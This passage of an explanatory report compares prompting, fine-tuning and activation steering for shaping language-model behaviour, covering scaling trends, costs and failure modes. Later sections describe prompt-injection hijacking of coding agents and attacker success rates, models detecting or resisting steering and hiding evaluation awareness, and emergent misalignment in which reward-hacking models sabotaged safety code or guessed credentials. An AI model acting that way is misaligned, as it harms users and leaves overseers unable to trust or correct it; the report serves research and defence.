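Here $y$ is the peak effect and $x$ is the number of weights in billions. The curve gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline occurs between the 7B and 13B models, and the curve levels off above zero. The curve has three adjustable constants and is fitted to only three data points, so it is weak evidence about any other model.

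Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) also found a decline when they steered two OLMo 2 models towards toxicity, sycophancy and two kinds of false statement. The 7B model consistently gave better results than the 32B model (*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*). In the Pythia family, however, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the number of steerable concepts, out of 23, rose from 5 in a model with 160 million weights to 9 in larger ones, then levelled off.

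Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers set the steering strength, since the same strength can be a gentle push in one model and a violent one in another. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, corrected for this by making the push a fixed fraction of the activation's length:

$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\hat{v}$$

In this formula, $\|h\|$ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, $\hat{v}$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and $c$ is the length of the added vector as a fraction of $\|h\|$. With $c = 0.2$, the added vector in every model is a fifth as long as a typical activation.

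They first used the common approach, with an uncorrected strength and a fixed layer. Steering then appeared to get more effective with size in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Next, they corrected the strength but kept a single hand-picked layer and fraction. The share of concepts that passed their tests became erratic, and could easily have been mistaken for a collapse in the larger models. When they instead chose the layer and fraction for each model using separate concepts, the share was between 71% and 100% at every size, with no significant trend. Steering also clearly affected all five larger models they tested, which had 24 to 72 billion weights.

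Their result can't rule out a moderate trend, and their test was easier than the caracara test. They measured whether a vector made words about Paris more likely than words about Tokyo after text that favoured neither city. Larger models could be just as easy to steer when the prompt leaves the next word open, but harder to steer into contradicting a fact they have learned.

Differences between model families can also hide the effect of size. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Two of the methods turn worked examples into a vector. A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, after the model has read ten examples. A *task vector* is the activation at one layer after five examples, and it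 replaces the activation at that layer when the model answers a new question. If either method works, the model performs the task as though the examples were still in its prompt.

The researchers used 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capital cities and translating words. They counted how often each method reached a given fraction of the accuracy that the same model achieved with five examples in its prompt:

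| Method | At least half | At least 90% | Full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer found | 69% | 35% | 16% |

In most cases, five examples in the prompt worked better than a vector made from examples. The best layer varied widely between models, and some models did not respond at any layer. But all seven models with at least 13 billion weights did reasonably well with task vectors, so large size did not seem to be the problem.

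The third method, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual by favouring tokens that a late layer scores higher than an earlier layer does. On TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of the first 7B Llama model from 26% to 32%, but it did not improve either of the Llama 3 models and lowered the accuracy of the 72B Qwen 2 model from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear explanation in the models' design or training. Since seemingly similar models can respond so differently, a trend within one family may not hold for another.

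### Recovering from steering and detecting it

A model can also start to follow a steering vector and then correct itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering was still on.

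When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of replies. The other four models, which had up to 27 billion weights, did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained such a restart. The researchers can't tell whether the 70B model's size, design or training made the difference. Their count also leaves out any recovery that wasn't explicit in the reply.

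Much of this recovery comes from the model responding to text it has already generated. The researchers had the same model continue the opening of a steered, off-topic reply without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Steering therefore made recovery harder but did not prevent it. After a correction, the steered model also stayed on topic better than it did after an equally long piece of on-topic text, which the researchers could not fully explain.

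A prompt can strengthen the effect. When told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, Llama 3.3 70B successfully recovered in 14.8% of replies, up from 3.8%. So an instruction can help the text of a conversation override a steering vector, at least when the two openly conflict.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes a way models could also resist steering silently. It hypothesizes that normal activations lie in separate regions, and that later layers pull a slightly altered activation back towards the region it came from. Steering would then work only when it pushes the activation into a different region. This might explain why weak steering can have so little effect, but it doesn't by itself imply that more capable models resist more.

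Detecting steering is a separate ability. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a "thought" might have been injected into their activations and asked whether they detected one. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. They could do so at the start of a reply, before the injection had affected any words they could read back. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that their false-alarm rate was about zero and cites a replication in an open 32-billion-parameter model. The two Opus models were the most capable that Lindsey tested, but the results also depended heavily on each model's post-training.

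Learning to detect steering does not seem to help a model resist it. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) used LoRA to train seven open models to report steering. The best one detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, up from 7.9% before training. When five of the models were steered towards wrong answers to factual questions, each trained version gave the intended wrong answer more often than the original, by 4 to 25 percentage points. At high steering strengths, the original models often produced nonsense, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. More capable models could therefore become better at detecting steering without becoming harder to steer.

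### Steering on frontier models

Steering still changed the behaviour of Anthropic's leading models in 2026. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for concepts such as particular emotions, and that steering along them changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. The same approach worked on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as its most capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card, steering with vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while vectors for negative emotions made them rarer. A developer might well have guessed the opposite, so a vector with a strong effect isn't necessarily easy to use.

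Results are less clear when steering is used to suppress evaluation awareness, the main concern of *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*. Subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in one test from 0% to 8%. On the later Claude Opus 4.6, such steering modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. But *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, reports that the steering mostly stopped the model from saying it was being tested and had little effect on awareness it didn't express. Judging the steering by the model's statements would therefore overestimate its effect.

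In June 2026, Anthropic announced plans to steer a model that customers were using. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of those models' system card, says that in a narrow set of cases Anthropic would alter a query and apply steering, without telling the user, to avoid helping with the development of frontier AI models. After heavy criticism, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours and now visibly sends such requests to an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists the revision among its changes. The revision is not evidence that the steering had failed.

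This work shows that steering still worked as of mid-2026. None of it compares a series of frontier models under the same conditions, so the effect could be shrinking.

### Which trend has the best evidence?

The best-supported finding is that prompting works better as models become more capable. The Gemini project compared the methods on the same data before and after an update, and only prompting improved dramatically. In AxBench, prompting scored much higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, but the trained vector did not. OpenAI also cited better instruction-following as a reason for closing its fine-tuning service. These sources measure different things, but they all favour prompting.

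Steering methods have also improved. On AxBench's tasks, trained vectors now score far higher than vectors made by simple averaging, and Yang and colleagues found that methods with a learned intervention tend to change behaviour with fewer side effects. But improvements on large models can be small. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), a newer method mostly added 1 to 3 points to the accuracy of models with 30 and 70 billion weights on reasoning and reading questions. Llama 3.3 70B already scored 98.6% on one of the three tests, so it had almost no room to improve there.

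The evidence is weakest for the claim that models resist steering more as they become more capable. The declines in Llama 2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 come from narrow tests, and the broadest comparison with corrected steering strengths found no significant trend. Only one model explicitly recovers from steering at a substantial rate, and even there recovery is rare. Resistance would matter most for tasks that prompts do badly, such as stopping a model from recognising a test.

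Another such job is generating examples of bad behaviour, which companies need to train safety filters. Safety training makes models less likely to produce these examples on request. For three of the four behaviours that Deshpande and colleagues studied, the best filters trained on steered examples beat those trained on prompted ones, although only 41 of the 136 steering set-ups did this. Prompting will probably get worse at this task as models become safer, so steering could gain ground here even while it loses ground in ordinary products.

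## What does each method cost to set up and run?

Computation is usually the smallest cost. Training a LoRA addition, or *adapter*, for a small model costs less than a dollar, and making a simple steering vector costs even less. Staff time, hosting and redoing the work for each new model cost far more. Prompting is normally the cheapest method in all three areas.

### Making the change

The broadband company can write its line against compliments in minutes, plus time for testing, which every method needs.

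For fine-tuning, it also needs its thousand plain replies. If each message and reply total 300 tokens and training goes through the set three times, the service bills for 900,000 tokens. The table uses July 2026 rates from Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing* (2026), Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026) and Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, along with the prices for existing customers in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November:

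| Service and model | Price per million training tokens | Cost of this job |
|---|---|---|
| Tinker, LoRA on Qwen3-8B | $0.44 | $0.40 |
| Together AI, LoRA, up to 16 billion weights | $0.48 | $0.43 |
| Fireworks AI, LoRA, up to 16 billion weights | $0.50 | $0.45 |
| Fireworks AI, LoRA, over 300 billion weights | $10.00 | $9.00 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | $25.00 | $22.50 |

Fireworks charges twice as much for full fine-tuning as for LoRA. Reinforcement learning can cost much more. OpenAI charges $100 per hour of training for o4-mini, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*. But the broadband company's main expense would be writing or correcting the replies. At three minutes each, a thousand would take an employee 50 hours.

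A difference-in-means vector needs no training. One GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, could process 200 example replies in a few seconds. The company would still need contrasting examples, which all the steering methods compared in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* require, and would have to find a good layer and strength. Testing ten strengths at each of five layers on 100 messages would produce 5,000 replies to grade. Another model could grade them for perhaps $10, but someone would have to set up the search and notice when a vector has spoiled the writing.

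### Why parameter counts matter little

Steering papers often point out how few numbers a steering vector contains. Take a model with about 7 billion weights, 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$. A vector for one layer has 4,096 numbers. A rank-1 LoRA addition to a matrix has one number for each row and one for each column. In a simple design, each layer has four attention matrices measuring $d$ by $d$ and two feed-forward matrices measuring $d$ by $4d$, so the adapter has

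$$32 \times (4 \times 2d + 2 \times 5d) = 576d = 2{,}359{,}296$$

numbers, or 576 times as many as the vector.

The gap has little effect on the price of training. Most of the computation goes into running every example through the whole model and then working backwards to find out how to adjust the numbers, and the company has to do this whether it trains a vector or an adapter. Together AI sets its training price by the size of the model and the kind of training, so a smaller adapter on the same model isn't cheaper.

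Storage is cheap too. At two bytes per number, the vector takes up 8 kilobytes and the adapter 4.7 megabytes. OpenAI charges ten cents per gigabyte per day to store searchable files, and at that rate the adapter would cost about 16 cents a year.

### The running cost of a 400-token instruction

Suppose the company's full instruction on tone is 400 tokens long. A customer's message has 100 tokens and the reply has 200. The model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so the message and reply take

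$$300 \times 2 \times 7 \text{ billion} = 4.2 \text{ trillion operations}$$

Processing the instruction takes another 5.6 trillion, which more than doubles the total.

*Prompt caching* avoids most of this. The server processes the instruction once and stores its *keys and values*, the numbers that later tokens need in order to attend to it. Each later token still has to compare itself with the 400 stored positions and average their values, which takes $4 \times 400 \times d \times 32$, or about 0.21 billion, operations. The other methods need even less:

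| Method | Extra operations per request | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, no caching | 5.7 trillion | 135% |
| Instruction, cached | 63 billion | 1.5% |
| Rank-1 LoRA, kept separate | 1.4 billion | 0.03% |
| Steering vector at one layer | 1.2 million | 0.00003% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 0 | 0 |

Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, made a similar comparison for longer conversations. Wu, the first author of AxBench, objects to researchers calling steering cheap without comparing it with a short prompt. For a 400-token instruction in a 16,384-token context, Wu's text gives an overhead of 0.001% and the accompanying table gives 0.06%. Wu's own formula gives neither:

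$$\frac{400 \times 192}{16{,}384 \times 192 + 4 \times 4{,}096^2} \approx 0.11\%$$

The 192 comes from the size of a single attention head, although a model like this has dozens in each layer. The formula also leaves out the feed-forward matrices, which hold two thirds of a layer's weights in the simple design above. Including all the heads and matrices, an instruction of $x$ tokens in a context of $C$ tokens accounts for this share of the work on each new token:

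$$\frac{2xd}{12d^2 + 2Cd} = \frac{x}{6d + C} = \frac{400}{24{,}576 + 16{,}384} \approx 0.98\%$$

The result is about nine times what Wu's formula gives and nearly a thousand times the figure in the text. It still assumes caching, because Wu didn't count the initial processing of the instruction. Even so, Wu is right that a short, cached instruction adds little computation to a long conversation.

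Counting operations can understate the resources a cached instruction uses, though. To generate each token, the GPU also has to read the instruction's stored keys and values from memory. In this model, they take up 210 megabytes, so the GPU reads 42 gigabytes of them over a 200-token reply.

In July, an Nvidia H100 GPU cost $3.99 an hour on demand at Together AI. If the GPU ran at 40% of its maximum speed, processing the instruction afresh would cost about $16 per million requests. Reading the keys and values would add as much as $14, whether or not the instruction was cached. Many newer models store at most a quarter as many keys and values, which lowers that maximum to $3.50 or less. Some software also reads a shared instruction once for a whole group of conversations.

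On a closed model, the customer pays the provider's prices instead. For GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A million of these requests would cost $2,200 without the instruction. The instruction would add $800 without caching, or $40 with caching plus a dollar or two a month to store it again every half hour.

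### Why steering costs more in practice

Steering requires very little arithmetic, but it can still slow down a service. Serving software records the full sequence of GPU operations in advance and replays it for each token. Research tools often interrupt this sequence to let Python code change the activations, which leaves the GPU waiting for instructions. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) steered one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with two such tools, NNsight and TransformerLens, which increased the time between tokens by 154% and 443%, respectively. Their own system builds steering into the recorded sequence, and the increase was only 1.2%.

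Other measurements fall in between. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), ordinary steering raised the time per token from about 10 to 15 milliseconds, while a single change to the stored keys and values added almost no time. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) steered one layer of a model with 1.5 billion weights, which reduced its output speed by 10% on short replies and 4% on longer ones. The percentage loss would probably be smaller in a larger model, which takes longer to produce each token.

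Running sparse autoencoders takes much more computation because they multiply the activations by very large matrices. Blum and colleagues found that reading one layer with an autoencoder increased the time between tokens by 3% to 9%, and reading five increased it by 14% to 43%. On a model with 70 billion weights, the five autoencoders used 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs. Removing them let the server handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

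### Serving many customers at once

Processing tokens from many customers in one *batch* makes a server cheaper to run. If those customers need different vectors, the software has to add each vector to the right tokens, and the batch changes constantly as replies start and finish. *vLLM-Lens*, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, tracks where each request begins and ends and applies that request's vector only to its own tokens. It works on open-weight models with up to a trillion weights.

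Steering can also interfere with prompt caching. If a vector changes the activations while the model processes the system prompt, the stored keys and values are wrong for a customer who needs a different vector. *OrigaMI* doesn't yet support different interventions on requests that share a cached prompt. A business with ten vectors might need ten cached copies of the same system prompt, unless it applies the vectors only to the replies.

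LoRA has a similar trade-off. According to Fireworks AI's *Deploying Trained Models*, a model with a merged adapter runs as fast as the original, but each merged model needs its own deployment. If several adapters share a deployment, the first token often takes 10% to 30% longer to arrive, and the server can handle less traffic. Shared adapters also don't work with the compressed 8-bit and 4-bit versions that Fireworks uses by default for many models.

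Hosting can cost more than training. One H100 at $3.99 an hour costs about $2,900 a month, even if customers hardly use it, while training the adapter costs 45 cents. Fireworks now charges by the token to serve adapters for some models, which removes this fixed cost. A business with its own GPUs can train an adapter in the cloud and copy it to its own machines, as RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a Stanford guide, suggests.

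Goodfire's hosted steering service also charged by the token. *Trial Pricing* lists $0.18 per million tokens for a model with 8 billion weights and $0.88 for one with 70 billion. Goodfire could therefore sell steering without dedicating a GPU to each customer, but it has since deprecated the service.

### Software support for steering

Steering has become much easier to run on open-weight models, though mostly through add-ons. vLLM, one of the most widely used serving programs, can export activations but can't change them without a plug-in. IBM researchers have released one. Its latest version, described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 4 November 2026), lets each request set its own vector, layer and strength, and normally keeps the recorded sequence of GPU operations intact.

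SGLang, another serving program, lets operators attach code that runs inside the model. According to SGLang's *Model Hooks*, the program attaches this code at start-up and runs it on every pass, so giving each customer a different vector would take extra work. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their system lacks the memory isolation between interventions that a production service would need.

In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, Goedecke (2026) calls steering a "middle class" idea because AI companies can train their models instead, and people who use closed models can't access the activations. People running open-weight models can use steering, but they can usually get the same result with a prompt. For example, DwarfStar 4, a program for running one DeepSeek model, includes steering, but its first demonstration was a vector for verbosity, which a prompt can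 also control. In May 2026, Goedecke expected any practical applications to be apparent within six months. The software improved over that period, but no widely used application seems to have emerged.

### When the model changes

Moving to a new model takes the least work with prompts, but speed tests don't measure this work. An adapter can be used only with the model it was trained on. Fireworks tells customers to pair each adapter with the exact model version used in training, because even a public copy with the same name may have slightly different weights.

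A steering vector doesn't carry over either. If the company has kept its contrasting examples, it can compute a new difference-in-means vector in seconds, which is an advantage over fine-tuning. But it has to search again for a layer and strength, and check that steering still helps. On Gemini 1.5, a routine update turned steering's 12-point lead over prompting into a slight deficit.

### When could cost change the choice?

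Computing costs alone are unlikely to make an ordinary business switch from prompting to steering. Suppose the broadband company already runs the 7-billion-weight model on its own GPUs, and an engineer spends a week, costing $4,000, replacing the 400-token instruction with a vector. The company saves at most $30 per million requests, so it needs more than 130 million requests to recover the cost. With caching and a newer model that stores fewer keys and values, it needs more than a billion requests, and it would probably change models before handling that many.

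The case for steering is even weaker for a company using a closed model, because it would first have to move to an open-weight one. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, removing the cached instruction saves $40 per million requests, which would pay for an H100 only at about 73 million requests a month.

Businesses with long prompts have a stronger financial reason to switch methods, but mainly to fine-tuning. A cached prompt of 10,000 tokens costs $1,000 per million requests on GPT-6.2 Sol. Most of a prompt that long is likely to be detailed rules and facts, which a steering vector can't easily replace. Fine-tuning, including context distillation, could build the stable parts into the model, while facts that change often, such as this month's tariffs, should stay in the prompt. At tens of millions of requests a month, the savings could pay for specialist staff.

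The small size of steering vectors could matter for a service that offers thousands of personal styles. Ten thousand vectors would take up 82 megabytes, while as many of the rank-1 adapters would take up 47 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an H100. Fireworks AI also limits each deployment to 100 adapters, according to its *Cost structure*. But a short sentence in each customer's prompt would also be cheap, so steering would be worth using only if it produced a noticeably better style.

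Steering is easiest for the leading AI companies to adopt because they already have access to the activations and employ the specialists. They could afford an overhead of 1% or 2% if they steered only the few requests that needed it. If a change should apply to every conversation, they could train it into the weights, which would add nothing to the cost of running the model.

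## How does each method fail?

Other text in the input can override a prompt. Fine-tuning can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Steering can work on some inputs but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. A business can fix most prompting failures by editing a sentence in the prompt, but nobody has found a way to prevent all such failures when an attacker controls part of the input.

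### Wording and length

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed the accuracy of a Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points by altering only the prompt's formatting, such as separators and spacing (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023). Newer models are probably much less sensitive to such changes, but how a developer words a rule still matters.

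In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) measured this by putting a rule in the system prompt and having the user ask the model to break it. When the rule was a plain statement, 32 model configurations kept to it 78.3% of the time on average. Extra clauses, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised this to 93.2%. The researchers then added a scripted refusal for the model to give, and the average fell to 85.0%, partly because a model now had to both keep the rule and produce the script. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1% at this step, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. The broadband company should therefore retest its prompt whenever it changes models.

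Models also miss instructions when a prompt contains many of them. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked models to write a business report containing a list of keywords. With 500 keywords, the best model included only 68%. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that performance was 39% lower on average when requirements were spread over several turns than when the same requirements were given in one message. Putting the separate pieces into a single message recovered most of the loss, so the main cause was spreading them over turns rather than how the researchers had divided the task.

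These were 2025 models, and current ones probably do better. Developers can also remedy the problem by cutting rules that no longer matter, repeating the important ones near the end of the input, and having the software restart long conversations from a summary.

### Hostile text in the prompt

A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model will read. Suppose the broadband company's chatbot reads incoming emails, and one contains a line telling it to forward another customer's details. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the common explanation that this can work because language models have no built-in mechanism for separating instructions from data.

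Developers try to train this separation in. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI does it. They start with a precise version of the priority rule. Let $R_0$ be all possible replies, and let $S_i$ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of source $i$, counting down from the most trusted source. The replies still allowed after source $i$ are

$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap S_i$$

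where $\cap$ picks out the replies that are in both sets. If there are none, the model ignores source $i$ and $R_i$ is the same as $R_{i-1}$.

If the system prompt forbids compliments and a customer asks for a short answer, the model should follow both instructions by giving a short answer without compliments. If the customer asks for a compliment, the instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the customer's request.

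During training, a second model writes messages meant to make the first one break a rule, and revises them based on which ones work. A short program checks each reply, and reinforcement learning rewards the first model for keeping the rule. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, then paid 127 people to attack it and let them refine their attacks. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model checked each reply, they succeeded on 7.1%.

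The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. It could also have made the model too cautious. The researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and without them the model's score for handling permitted requests dropped from 0.95 to 0.83.

How well models resist conflicting lower-priority instructions varies with the source of the instruction, the model and the action requested. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models followed the higher-priority instruction 84.6% of the time when the conflict came from the user, but only 69.6% when it came from text that a tool returned. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injected instruction, while Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4%. Models resisted 94% of attempts to make a support agent close other people's tickets, but only 46% of attempts to change the language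 of a reply, presumably because developers have trained hardest against the most damaging actions.

These attacks came from fixed templates, though, and an attacker who can adapt does much better. The security firm Gray Swan builds an automated attacker called Shade. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports how often two versions of it succeeded in hijacking coding agents:

| Model, with thinking on | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
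|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The *probes* are a separate safeguard that inspects tool output before the model acts on it. Opus 5 looked fairly safe until Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks.

The table exaggerates the danger to a typical user. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used to test it, and the attacker had 200 attempts at each. A filter for cybersecurity content also diverted many of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 by the stronger attacker came through this older model. In web browsing, 2.09% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, and none succeeded with the strongest safeguards. Those attacks had been developed against an older Claude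 model. But the coding results do show that one attacker's low success rate is a poor guide to how often the next will succeed.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed $1 - 0.953^{100} \approx 99\%$ of the time. The measured 63% is lower, presumably because some targets are much harder than others, but it is still far too high for an agent that can spend money.

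More training data doesn't always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may just repeat the same attack. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) argues that a model can internally give too much weight to a user's request, and proposes steering the model as it runs to correct this. In the earlier comparisons, steering vectors trained with RePS also withstood hostile users better than instructions did.

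The most dependable protection is in the software outside the model. If the broadband chatbot's software can open only the current customer's account, an injected sentence can't make the chatbot reveal another customer's details.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A surprising failure of fine-tuning is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for dictators and dangerous advice, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

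Since the researchers had selected those questions, the 20% rate overstates how often the model misbehaved in general. On a broader set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, so coding practice alone wasn't responsible. Training on the same flawed code produced almost none when the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class. The misalignment apparently arose because the answers deceived the user. One explanation is that a model can produce the training examples more easily by playing a malicious assistant, and a malicious assistant also gives bad answers about other things.

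Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after such training. One feature that had become more active was associated with text by or about morally questionable characters. Steering towards that feature made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it made the fine-tuned model behave better.

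It still isn't obvious why a model would learn to be generally malicious when it could just learn to write bad code. Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), who are a separate group from Alex Turner's, studied this with cleaner examples. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, they trained models on bad medical advice and similar data, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time from models that almost always stayed coherent. Even a rank-1 LoRA addition was enough. In a follow-up, they produced a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects:

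$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on medical examples} + \lambda \, \text{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{fine-tuned on other subjects})$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training drifted towards general misalignment, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights. Narrow misalignment was also possible, but ordinary training didn't find it because general misalignment was easier to reach.

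Developers can also cause the problem by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave an Anthropic model information about how to cheat on real coding tasks, then trained it on those tasks. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved elsewhere, and sometimes sabotaged the code of a safety research project. Standard safety training then fixed its behaviour in chats but not in all its work as an agent.

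In 2026, Anthropic found that some of the environments in which it trained Claude Mythos 5.1 to use a computer had rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials. Related cheating then appeared in environments that the company had kept out of training. This case is milder than a model that praises dictators, because the behaviour spread only to other computer tasks, but it shows that a leading developer can still reward the wrong behaviour without noticing.

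Researchers have tested several remedies:

- *Retraining.* Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples brought a misaligned model back to normal.
- *Inoculation prompting.* The developer adds a line to the training prompts that openly asks for the bad behaviour, then removes it when the model goes into use. The prompt already accounts for the behaviour, so training has less reason to change the model's general character. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, telling the model that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated.
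- *Preventative steering.* Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, add a vector for the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. The vector pushes the activations towards the trait, so the weights don't have to.
- *Checking the data.* Anthropic audited all of its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from later training runs.

Inoculation works only if the developer knows what is wrong with the data, and the behaviour may return under a prompt that resembles the inoculation prompt used in training. Retraining is the most practical remedy for a business that discovers the problem late.

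### Lost skills and safeguards

Fine-tuning the broadband company's chatbot on a thousand plain replies about routers could make it worse at other tasks. This is a more ordinary risk than training on deceptive answers, which the company is unlikely to do.

Fine-tuning weakens safeguards especially easily. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, showed that training on a handful of harmful examples could make a model much less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Harmless instruction data had a similar but smaller effect. Adding safety examples to the training set reduced the damage but did not fully prevent it. The company could therefore make its chatbot less safe even if its training data contained no unsafe replies.

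How much a model forgets depends on the type of training. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that, in programming and mathematics, models trained with LoRA learned less than fully fine-tuned models but also forgot less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's old skills than training on example replies did, when both reached the same level on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning keeps this divergence small because the model learns from replies it already tends to write.

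The company could apply the same idea cheaply by having the model draft the thousand replies, having an employee delete the compliments, and training on the edited drafts. These would be closer to the model's normal writing than replies employees wrote from scratch.

### Steering that varies or reverses

A steering vector's average effect can hide failures on individual inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 250 multiple-choice questions to make each vector and 500 to test it. For each test question, they calculated

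$$m = \text{score}(y^+) - \text{score}(y^-)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour, $y^-$ is the one that doesn't, and the scores are those the model computes before softmax. Steering should increase $m$. It did so on average, but $m$ fell on about a third of the questions. For the best behaviour, it fell on 3%, and for the worst, on 50%.

The count includes even tiny falls in $m$, so not every counted fall changes the answer. The model is also small and dates from 2023. But Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) had already found the same fraction, a third, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They also found that reasonable changes to the prompt could stop some vectors from working. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) report in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* that many behaviours remained unsteerable at every layer and strength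 they tried.

The 2025 study also found a way to predict trouble. In the broadband example, the differences between flattering and plain replies were (3, 5), (3, 4) and (3, 3), which average to (3, 4). Now imagine that they had been (12, 6), (3, 4) and (−6, 2). The average is still (3, 4), so the steering vector would be exactly the same, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. We can check how well each difference $d$ agrees with the vector by computing their cosine similarity:

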